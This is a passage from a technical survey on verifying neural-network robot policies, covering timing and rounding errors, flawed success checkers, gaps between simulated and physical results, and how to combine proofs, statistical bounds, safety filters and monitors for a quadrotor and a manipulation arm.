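The controllers in ARCH-COMP 2026 issue commands at fixed intervals, 0.1 seconds apart in the cruise control benchmark and up to a second apart in others. Sasaki and colleagues note that immrax does not model these intervals, which is why it rejected the single pendulum that the other tools proved safe.

The opposite error, proving an unsafe system safe, is also possible. Suppose a policy sets a cart's velocity, in metres per second, to −5 times its distance in metres from the target. If the policy responds continuously, the cart always approaches the target. If it updates the command every 0.1 seconds, the distance halves with each command. If it updates every 0.5 seconds, the cart overshoots and ends up 50% farther from the target after each command. A safety proof for the continuous policy would be correct, but the cart updated every 0.5 seconds would still run off the end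 of its rail.

Large policies also take time to compute a command, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026), which tests policies for a low-cost arm, points out that simulated tests of language-model agents usually pause the simulator while the model computes. Its own tests do the same. Because of the pause, the delay has no effect on the simulated result.

The model's time steps can also introduce errors. To get discrete-time versions of its benchmarks, ARCH-COMP assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step. For a cart that swings freely on a frictionless spring, steps of 0.1 seconds make the modeled swing 2.7 times as wide after 20 seconds, although the real swing would stay the same. A search on this model could report a failure that the real cart never has.

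### Arithmetic

Proofs usually treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, while computers round at every operation. The rounding errors are tiny, but they have caused trouble in VNN-COMP, where the organisers check counterexamples by running the network. In earlier years, the organisers accepted a counterexample if it met the constraints to within a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that the tolerance changes the problem, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct.

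For example, suppose a network returns its input unchanged, allowed inputs lie between 0 and 1, and an output of 1.00005 or more is a violation. Tool A proves that no allowed input causes a violation. Tool B submits the input 1.00005 as a counterexample. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample is accepted because the input counts as allowed and its output is a violation. B has therefore solved a problem with a slightly wider input range than the original, which A solved.

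In 2026 the input has to meet the specification exactly, so B's counterexample fails. The organisers still allow small errors in the output, because the tool and the reference program may round differently. If B submits 1 instead, the output misses the violation threshold by 0.00005. This is within the tolerance of 0.0001, so the organisers class the answer as "correct with tolerance". B gets full points for it, but the organisers do not use it to penalise A's proof. Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, although the results now show which counterexamples are exact.

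Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds. In cases very close to a boundary, the verdict can depend on the software that runs the network, so the organisers fixed the software version. This makes the verdicts reproducible, but a robot may run the same network with different software or on a different chip. Some robots use 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.001 apart between 1 and 2.

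An engineer can usually account for rounding error by treating it as one more disturbance. If rounding changes the command by 0.01 m, the cart's next position changes by 0.005 m, which is small compared with pushes of 0.1 m. Rounding matters more when a policy chooses between options. The aircraft system in ARCH-COMP issues whichever of nine advisories has the highest score, so in a near tie a rounding error could change the advisory from "climb" to "descend".

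### A specification that omits what matters

Even a perfect model doesn't help if the specification is wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the checker programs that decide whether a simulated robot has completed its task. The checker for a bottle-shaking task reports success as soon as the robot lifts the bottle 3 cm. The checker for a task of placing an object on a stand reads the command sent to the gripper instead of the position of the fingers, and it accepted a computer mouse that the gripper was still holding 21 cm above the stand.

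Song and colleagues used a language model to find such errors. It reads the instruction and the checker's code separately, looks for differences, and proposes up to four situations in which the checker might be wrong. It then creates each situation in the simulator and runs the original checker. A second model judges the result from images without seeing the code. Across 142 tasks in three benchmarks, the first model proposed 568 situations, and the tests confirmed 61 defects in 49 tasks. Forty of the defects make a checker accept a run that does not follow the instruction, and 21 make it reject a run that does. Repairing the checkers changed the verdict for up to 9.1% of a policy's runs.

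Both kinds of defect affect verification. Because the bottle checker counts lifting as shaking, a proof based on it could conclude that a policy always shakes the bottle when it only lifts it. A checker that rejects valid runs would lead a falsifier to report counterexamples that aren't failures.

If the specification omits safety, a policy can satisfy it and still behave unsafely. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines separate safety rules for 200 household tasks, for example against spills and collisions. Fine-tuned vision-language-action models broke a safety rule in 6% to 21% of the runs in which they completed the task, depending on the model. Safety rules alone are not enough either. Models without fine-tuning obeyed the rules in 78% to 83% of runs, but in at least half of those they never touched any of the task's objects.

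### How closely simulated results match physical ones

Several recent studies run the same policies in simulation and on a robot. Hickok tested five policies trained without real data from the test setup: four vision-language-action models and one language-model agent. The policies ranked in the same order in both settings, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening at random. But simulation overestimated every policy's success rate by 9 to 31 percentage points.

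The ranking in the physical trials is less certain than the exact match suggests. The agent succeeded in 29 of 45 trials, and the model it uses for grasping succeeded in 24 of 45. The 95% intervals for their success rates are roughly 49% to 78% and 38% to 68%, so another 45 trials of each could well reverse their order.

Simulation can also underestimate a policy's performance on the robot. *GSWorld* (2025) tested two policies, ACT and π0, in photorealistic copies of real scenes, and both did worse in simulation than on the robot. *X2Real* (2026) found the same for the policy Wall-oss-0.5 on the first of its tasks.

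| Study | Training data | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GSWorld*, ACT | real | 41% | 50% |
| *GSWorld*, π0 | real | 43.5% | 55% |
| *X2Real*, first task | real | 80% | 100% |
| Hickok, five policies | no real data from the setup | 9 to 31 points higher than on the robot | – |

In these examples, policies did better in the setting they had trained for. This makes sense, because moving to the other setting changes both the images and the physics. If the pattern holds more widely, policies trained in simulation will tend to look safer in simulation than they are on the robot.

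How well simulation predicts real performance also depends on the type of task. In *X2Real*, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.96 for general manipulation but 0.74 once three precision tasks were included. In *RoboDojo* (2026), some policies ranked differently on real robots than in simulation, and the real tests revealed jerky movements and unsafe behaviour that the simulation scores did not fully capture. Faulty scoring may explain part of the change in ranking, since Song and colleagues found 12 defects in *RoboDojo*'s simulated checkers, nine of which reject valid runs.

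These studies mostly compare success rates, but failures matter more for verification. Peng and colleagues compared both, running three fine-tuned models on a simulated and a physical Franka arm. They tested 12 combinations of model, task and conditions, 30 times each on each arm. The correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for the rates at which the models broke safety rules.

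With only 12 combinations, an observed correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. Thirty runs also give only a rough estimate of each rate. The physical scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately, and a person judged safety on the real robot while a program judged it in simulation. The result gives no reason to trust a simulated violation rate as an estimate of the real one, but it doesn't show that the two rates are unrelated.

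The unsafe behaviour itself did recur on the robot, where one model, GR00T N1.6, knocked over an object before opening a drawer, as it had in simulation. A simulated failure can therefore be a useful warning of what might happen, even if the simulated failure rate is wrong. A statistical certificate from simulation has limited value, though, because even a correct bound of 1% on the simulated failure probability may be far too low for the robot.

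### How much a proof can offer for a physical system

Researchers in AI safety disagree about whether proofs can provide strong guarantees for systems that act in the physical world. Supporters of an approach called guaranteed safe AI want such systems to have three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. They state that the guarantee is relative to the world model.

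Critics reply that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the sciences have no complete set of symbolic rules for the physical world. Even with complete rules, a proof would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and for many problems nobody can collect it. They cite the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, for which engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the landing software but had no proof that the landing would succeed. By one estimate, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk on such missions.

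The objection that a proof needs complete physical rules and exact starting data is weak for a quadrotor in free flight. Reachability analysis needs only bounds that contain the real motion, and the laws of mechanics plus an allowance for drag and gusts can provide them. The analysis covers a whole set of starting states, and a motion-capture system can measure whether the drone is in that set. The guarantee no longer holds if a fan blows harder than the model allows, but the wind limit is an explicit assumption that an engineer can check by measuring the wind before take-off. The critics are still right that such a proof doesn't rule out a crash, since a rotor can break.

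The critics' case is much stronger for contact in clutter. Suppose the bottle's friction coefficient is known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.6. At 5 N per finger, the bottle would stay up at some coefficients in this range and fall at others, so the lift can't be proved safe. At 7 N, any coefficient above 0.28 is enough, so the lift can be proved safe, provided the bottle's weight is known and 7 N is known not to crush it. In a drawer full of unfamiliar objects, each has its own unknown weight, shape and friction, and some are hidden under others. Bounds wide enough to include all of this would probably allow almost any outcome.

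The critics also argue that it is hard to confirm that a physical robot matches the model in the proof. Hickok notes, for example, that servo offsets differ between copies of the same low-cost robot arm. An engineer can measure the offsets and include them in the bounds, but has to repeat the measurements as parts wear.

Supporters of formal guarantees often have narrower ones in mind, such as hardware that provably stops working outside a permitted area. The equivalent for a robot arm is a proof that the gripper never enters the space where a person sits. This proof requires a model of the arm, accurate joint sensors and a limit on how hard anything can push against the arm, but it doesn't require a model of how the objects in the drawer move.

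## Choosing and combining methods for a given robot

The most important choice is what to claim about the robot. An engineer might want to prove that a gripper never enters the space where a person sits. Whether the same arm clears a drawer often enough is a separate question and may require a different method.

### An order of work

1. Decide which claim the use requires: no run fails, runs fail with probability at most p, or a search found no failure.
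2. List what is available: equations of motion, the network's weights, a simulator, a distribution of conditions, time for physical trials.
3. Search for failures.
4. If the search finds none, attempt a proof or collect the runs for a bound. If neither is feasible, redesign the policy, the robot or the task.
5. Report the claim with its assumptions.

The choice of method depends first on how often the robot will run and how serious a failure would be. If a warehouse has 50 wheeled robots and each drives past a post 100 times a day, 300 days a year, they make 1.5 million runs a year. A failure probability of 1% then means 15,000 close passes a year. The owner may accept this if the post is steel, but may want less than one expected failure a year if a person stands there instead. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 4.5 million runs without a failure, or more than eight years at a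 minute each. A thousand simulators could finish in about three days, but few people would trust a simulator's failure rate to one part in a million, so a requirement this strict calls for a proof or a physical barrier such as a fence.

A failure probability is also the wrong thing to verify if someone other than the tester chooses the conditions. A child who tries to make the robot swerve does not draw disturbances from the tester's distribution, so the claim has to cover every run in a specified set.

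The list in step 2 rules out some methods immediately. Proving anything that depends on what the policy does requires its weights, and bounding its failure probability requires a distribution of conditions. If the equations of motion are missing, an engineer can train a network to predict the motion, but a proof then also needs a bound on that network's error.

The search for a failure comes before the proof because it is usually faster and because no tool can prove a false statement. CROWN-Reach needed 1.2 seconds to show that one double-pendulum controller fails and 67 seconds to prove the other one safe. The corners of the initial set, where every variable has its lowest or highest value, are a good place to start. JuliaReach found the double pendulum's failure at a corner, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the airplane also leaves its safe set from one, within seven commands. The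 ARCH-COMP quadrotor has six uncertain starting values, so testing every corner takes only 64 runs. But corners are only a first guess, because a robot that passes the post on different sides from different starts fails from some start in between.

If a proof attempt returns "unknown", the engineer can look for the cause by comparing the computed enclosure with simulated runs. If the enclosure grows while the runs stay close together, the bounds are probably loose, and the engineer can split the initial set, try a tool that uses other set shapes, or accept a smaller initial set. If the simulated runs come very close to the limit, the policy has too little margin, and retraining it is likely to help more than a better tool.

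For the wheeled robot, the final report might read: "In model f, policy version 12 keeps the robot at least 0.5 m from the post at every whole second from 0 to 6, for any start in the 0.4 m square, if the wheels slip sideways by at most 0.1 m each second." A reader can check each condition against the robot's actual use.

The table compares the main families of methods.

| Method | Access needed | Specifications | Claim obtained | Largest system shown | Usual way of failing |
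|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Simulator, policy's commands | Anything a program can judge from a run | A counterexample, or "none found" | Policy with 7 billion parameters | Misses rare failures |
| Statistical bound | Independent runs from a stated distribution | Anything a program or person can judge from a run | Failure probability at most p, with stated confidence | No limit from policy size; 12-state quadrotor in simulation | Conditions in use differ from those sampled |
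| Reachability analysis | Weights, equations, bounded sets | Mainly reaching and avoiding regions within a time limit | No run in the set fails | 12-state quadrotor, about 9,000 parameters | Enclosure too loose, verdict "unknown" |
| Certificate function | Weights, one-step model | Staying in a region, settling at a target | No run from the region fails, with no time limit | Planar quadrotor | No valid certificate found |
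| Hamilton-Jacobi grid | Equations, bounds on the commands | Reaching and avoiding regions | All starts that are safe against the worst disturbance | Three state variables plus time | Grid exceeds the computer's memory |
| Discrete abstraction | Weights, simple equations | Nearly any temporal requirement, including endless ones | Every run satisfies it | Two-dimensional quadrotor with lidar | Too many cells |
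| Safety filter | Model of the robot, accurate state | Safety only | Robot stays safe whatever the policy commands | Policy of any size on a robot with a verified safe set | Blocks the task |
| Runtime monitor | Signals during operation | Anything measurable during the run | An alarm | Real one-armed and two-armed robots | Alarm late or missing |

### Formality against versatility

Manganaris and colleagues sort verification methods by the specifications they support. Discrete abstraction supports the most. The checker divides the state space into cells and draws an arrow from one cell to another if the policy might take the robot from the first to the second. Because the resulting graph is finite, a program can search it to check requirements on endless behaviour. For example, it can check that a patrol robot keeps returning to both of two offices forever, which a reachable set for the next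 six seconds can't establish.

Finding the transitions between cells requires simple dynamics, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as in a Hamilton-Jacobi grid. Manganaris and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2019), who assume linear dynamics and a ReLU network for a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor with a lidar. Manganaris and colleagues say it is unrealistic in most cases to assume that a discrete model can represent the environment faithfully.

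Reachability analysis supports fewer specifications, mainly reaching one region while avoiding another, but scales better. Certificate functions support fewer still. All three families produce proofs, so moving from the first to the third narrows the range of specifications without weakening the guarantee. Manganaris and colleagues place falsification and runtime monitoring outside this order because these methods give up the proof rather than the range of specifications. They also say certificate functions have the advantage of needing no explicit model of the system. A certificate can be trained on recorded runs without a model, but verifying it at every state still requires one.

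The survey by Manganaris and colleagues finds that the field increasingly relies on scalable numerical methods and uses discrete abstraction less. They consider computing reachable sets from samples and training neural networks to approximate a value function or a certificate among the most promising methods. They expect progress to come from "carefully conceding the currently offered strong guarantees" in return for scale and weaker assumptions. For long tasks in uncertain surroundings, they consider probabilistic guarantees over short durations the most feasible.

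A strong safety guarantee over a short period can become a weak one over a longer period. Suppose a robot is safe with at least 99% probability in every ten-second stretch. Ten minutes contain 60 such stretches, and their risks of up to 1% each can add up to 60%, so the guarantee for the whole ten minutes is only 40%. Guaranteeing 99% for ten minutes this way requires a risk below 0.017% in each stretch.

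### Which limits are permanent

A tool that can only run the policy can never be sound in general, even with better search algorithms or faster computers, because a policy with a flaw between the tested states gives the same results as one without it. An engineer can get around this limit by obtaining the weights, by proving a bound on how steeply the robustness changes, or by adding a filter that keeps the robot safe whatever the policy does. Buyers should therefore negotiate access to the weights before signing a contract for a policy.

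The limit on size, by contrast, has changed over time. According to Manganaris and colleagues, early tools enclosed the network's outputs in a box and passed the box to a separate program for the robot's motion, so errors built up quickly. In 2019, the tool Sherlock instead approximated the network with a polynomial, which made the reachable sets more precise. Later tools added other set shapes and more types of network, and researchers have begun work on transformers.

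Controllers with proofs are still far smaller than policies such as OpenVLA. The quadrotor controller in ARCH-COMP has about 9,000 parameters, and OpenVLA has almost 800,000 times as many. If the largest controller with a proof doubled in size every year, it would take about 20 years to reach OpenVLA's present size.

ARCH-COMP reused the same 12 benchmarks in 2026, so it didn't test tools on larger networks, and its results can't currently show how fast the limit is moving. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that harder benchmarks with larger networks would drive the next phase of development.

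Verification will probably remain somewhat difficult, because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. But an engineer who trains the policy can avoid the worst case by choosing a smaller network or training it to be easy to verify.

### Tools that search and prove

The tools in ARCH-COMP already combine simulation with proof. When one of CORA's random simulations violates the specification, the tool checks the violation by computing a reachable set around that run. This set usually stays narrow because it starts from a single state instead of the whole initial set. If the entire set lies outside the safe region at some moment, the violation can't be due to the simulator's approximations. If all the random runs satisfy the specification, CORA attempts a proof.

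JuliaReach confirms its counterexamples in the same way, but its developers choose the starting state. CROWN-Reach bounds the network and the motion, and it also includes a falsifier that samples runs. On the aircraft benchmark, random simulation alone refuted five of the eight cases, each in about 0.2 seconds or less.

In these tools, a proof method checks what the search has found. Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, use proofs to decide where to search. The controllers they test are ordinary programs written by hand, while a neural network models the machine that the program controls. Each program chooses between branches, for example one rule for speeds above 80 mph and another for lower speeds. With four branches and ten steps, there are about a million possible sequences of branches. RampoNN explores them as a tree:

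1. Compute the range of commands that each branch can output.
2. Push the set of possible states through the network that models the machine, using those ranges.
3. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the robustness of all the resulting runs.
4. If the lower bound is positive, discard this part of the tree, because no run in it fails. If the upper bound is negative, every run in it fails. Otherwise, follow the branches further.
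5. Run an ordinary falsifier on the sequences that remain uncertain.

The method depends on tight bounds, because loose ones leave almost every sequence uncertain. RampoNN therefore uses networks whose units compute polynomials in Bernstein form. Such a polynomial lies between its smallest and largest Bernstein coefficients. For example, x − x² on the interval from 0 to 1 has Bernstein coefficients 0, 0.5 and 0, which bound it between 0 and 0.5. Its true range is 0 to 0.25, while plain interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1.

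One of the test systems is a car engine whose model has up to 17 million parameters. For the largest Bernstein network, the computed set had about 20 times the volume of a box around sampled outputs. For a ReLU network of similar size, analysed with α-CROWN, the ratio was about 18,700. The paper's text describes the Bernstein set as only 19% larger than the sampled box, but its table gives 1,901%, which matches the listed volumes. Higher-degree polynomials made the engine model far more accurate but loosened the bounds. With four layers of 2,048 units, going from degree 4 to degree 8 reduced the prediction error from 0.24 to 0.0014 and raised the volume ratio from about 8 to 18.

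Tsujio and colleagues compared RampoNN with three other methods on the engine and a water tank, with a limit of three hours per run. An unguided falsifier and a version of RampoNN with ReLU networks both ran out of time. An earlier tool that searches the tree without reachable sets finished but found fewer failures. RampoNN was up to 98.27% faster, or about 58 times as fast if that figure is the reduction in run time.

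Tsujio and colleagues also used RampoNN to repair an engine controller, which must keep the car below 100 mph or the engine below 4,300 rpm for 30 seconds. RampoNN found a failure in the first version in 40 seconds. The developer added a separate rule for speeds above 80 mph, and RampoNN found a new failure in 64 seconds, in which the controller switches to that rule halfway through the run. RampoNN analyzed the third version for 17 minutes and found no failure. This is not a complete proof, because a falsifier checked the few sequences that remained uncertain, and Tsujio and colleagues acknowledge that the falsifier can miss failures.

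A neural policy has far too many linear regions to treat each as a branch, but the same idea works with regions of starting states. Suppose a reachability tool divides the wheeled robot's starting square into 16 tiles and proves 15 of them safe. The tester then has to search only the remaining tile. If that tile contains the 1 cm patch from which the robot fails, random starts within the tile hit the patch once in 100 runs on average, compared with once in 1,600 across the whole square.

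The partial proof also improves a statistical bound. If starts are spread evenly over the square, one in 16 falls in the unproved tile. After 300 clean runs from that tile, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure probability for the whole square is at most about 0.06%. Without the proof, the same bound would take almost 4,800 clean runs.

FABRIC's search for states that must reach a goal benefits in a similar way. On attitude control, an older tool called BURNS sampled the whole six-dimensional operating region and found no usable set, even with 50 million samples. Akinwande and colleagues sample only inside a much smaller box around the states that can reach the goal, and all three versions of their method found a set and proved it valid. On the easier TORA benchmark, BURNS found a larger set than any of theirs but did not certify it.

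### A quadrotor with a small network

Suppose an engineer wants to fly the ARCH-COMP quadrotor in an indoor hall, where its controller must bring it to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 m within five seconds. The controller's weights and the quadrotor's equations of motion are available, so the engineer can aim for the strongest guarantee.

Searching for a failure by simulating the 64 corners and 1,000 random starts requires about half a billion multiplications for the network, which a laptop can do in seconds. If no run fails, the engineer starts the proof, which took CORA 33 seconds.

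The proof leaves three gaps:

- The specification concerns only the altitude, so the drone could drift into a wall. This is the cheapest gap to close, because the reachable set already includes the sideways positions. The engineer only has to compare them with the size of the hall.
- The benchmark's equations contain no wind or other disturbance. The engineer has to add a bounded disturbance and run the proof again, and the published results don't show whether it would still succeed.
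- The drone starts perfectly level in the proof. The engineer can add small ranges for the angles, but the tool may then return "unknown".

If it does, the engineer can use a statistical bound for tilted starts. Bounding the failure probability at 0.1% with 99% confidence requires 4,603 simulated runs without a failure. At five seconds each, these would take 6.4 hours even if the simulator ran no faster than real time.

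The engineer then has to check the model's error bounds against the real drone. At two minutes per flight, including the reset, 300 independent flights take ten hours.

If the proof with wind succeeds, the engineer can make three claims. First, in the model, every run from a level start within the stated ranges reaches the altitude band without leaving the hall, for any wind up to the stated limit. Second, with 99% confidence, at most 0.1% of simulated runs from tilted starts fail, for a stated distribution of tilts. Third, the real drone stayed within the model's error bounds in 300 flights. The computing takes less than a day, so the flights and the work of choosing the error bounds will probably take most of the effort.

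If the real errors are larger than the proof allows, the engineer may have to retrain the policy. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* suggests that training with noise in the observations and commands can help. On a physical cart-pole, the policy trained with noise settled within 1.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the one trained without noise took 14 to 19 seconds. On a real quadrotor, the policy trained with noise flew more smoothly and stayed closer to its path, though the one trained without noise finished the course faster. A retrained policy needs a new proof and new simulated runs.

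### A manipulation policy with billions of parameters

Suppose a vision-language-action policy with seven billion parameters clears a kitchen table while a person sits at one end. Its size and camera inputs make a proof about the policy itself infeasible, so it helps to divide the requirement into parts. The arm must never enter the person's space, it should rarely spill or break anything, and it should usually put the objects where they belong.

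The first part can be proved if the proof doesn't depend on the policy. The engineer puts a safety filter between the policy and the motors, and the filter uses the arm's joint sensors instead of the camera. If the arm moves at no more than 0.5 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s² and takes 0.1 seconds to react, it needs about 11 cm to stop, so the filter has to start braking at least that far from the boundary. The engineer must prove that the arm can brake this hard in every pose and with the heaviest load it may carry. A Hamilton-Jacobi grid is impractical here because an arm with seven joints has 14 state variables and would need 10^28 grid points. A slower arm or a mechanical stop would make the proof easier.

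For the other two parts, a search quickly shows whether the policy always succeeds. Kanwal and colleagues found that GR00T-N1.6 failed in about 36% of random simulated scenes. At that rate, ten random scenes have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. The engineer can then estimate how often the arm fails instead of trying to prove that it always succeeds.

Simulated failure rates can differ a lot from real ones, so the rates have to be measured on the physical arm. Suppose the policy, after further training, fails to clear an object in 20 of 200 trials and spills something in three. The 95% intervals are 6% to 15% for failing the task and 0.3% to 4.3% for spilling. At two minutes per trial, the tests take just under seven hours. If the owner requires a spill rate below 1%, these trials are not enough to show that the policy meets it, and the policy may well need more training first.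 Even if the policy spilled nothing, it would take about 300 trials to show a rate below 1%.

A runtime monitor may reduce the damage from the failures that remain. Manganaris and colleagues cite monitors used on real robot arms. Some raise an alarm when the robot enters an unfamiliar state, and others use a vision-language model to check whether the task is going well. The engineer should run the trials with the monitor and the filter on, so that the measured rates apply to the system people will use.

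The engineer can then claim that the arm stays out of the person's space, provided the sensors and brakes work as specified and the person stays in that space. The engineer can also report the two measured failure rates, with their intervals, for this kitchen, these objects and this version of the policy. The trials must be repeated after each policy update, but the proof for the filter remains valid because it does not depend on the policy.

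### What aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA intends the proposal to maintain the current level of safety and later to allow AI in further areas of aviation. EASA's earlier joint project with Daedalean, which develops neural networks for aircraft, shows more clearly when developers have to provide evidence.

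EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) describes a W-shaped development process, adapted from the V-shaped process common in engineering. In the V-shaped process, developers break requirements down into parts and then test the finished parts against them. The W adds a second round of checks for machine learning. Developers verify the learning process after training, and verify the network again after implementing it for the aircraft. The process also includes an independent check of the data and learning before developers verify the requirements for the component and the larger system.

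This sequence affects how far a proof applies, though it doesn't prescribe a proof, a statistical bound or a search for any stage. A proof about the trained network belongs to the first check. If the aircraft's computer then runs the network with 16-bit numbers, the developer has to repeat the proof for the rounded network or show that the original proof leaves enough margin for the rounding errors.
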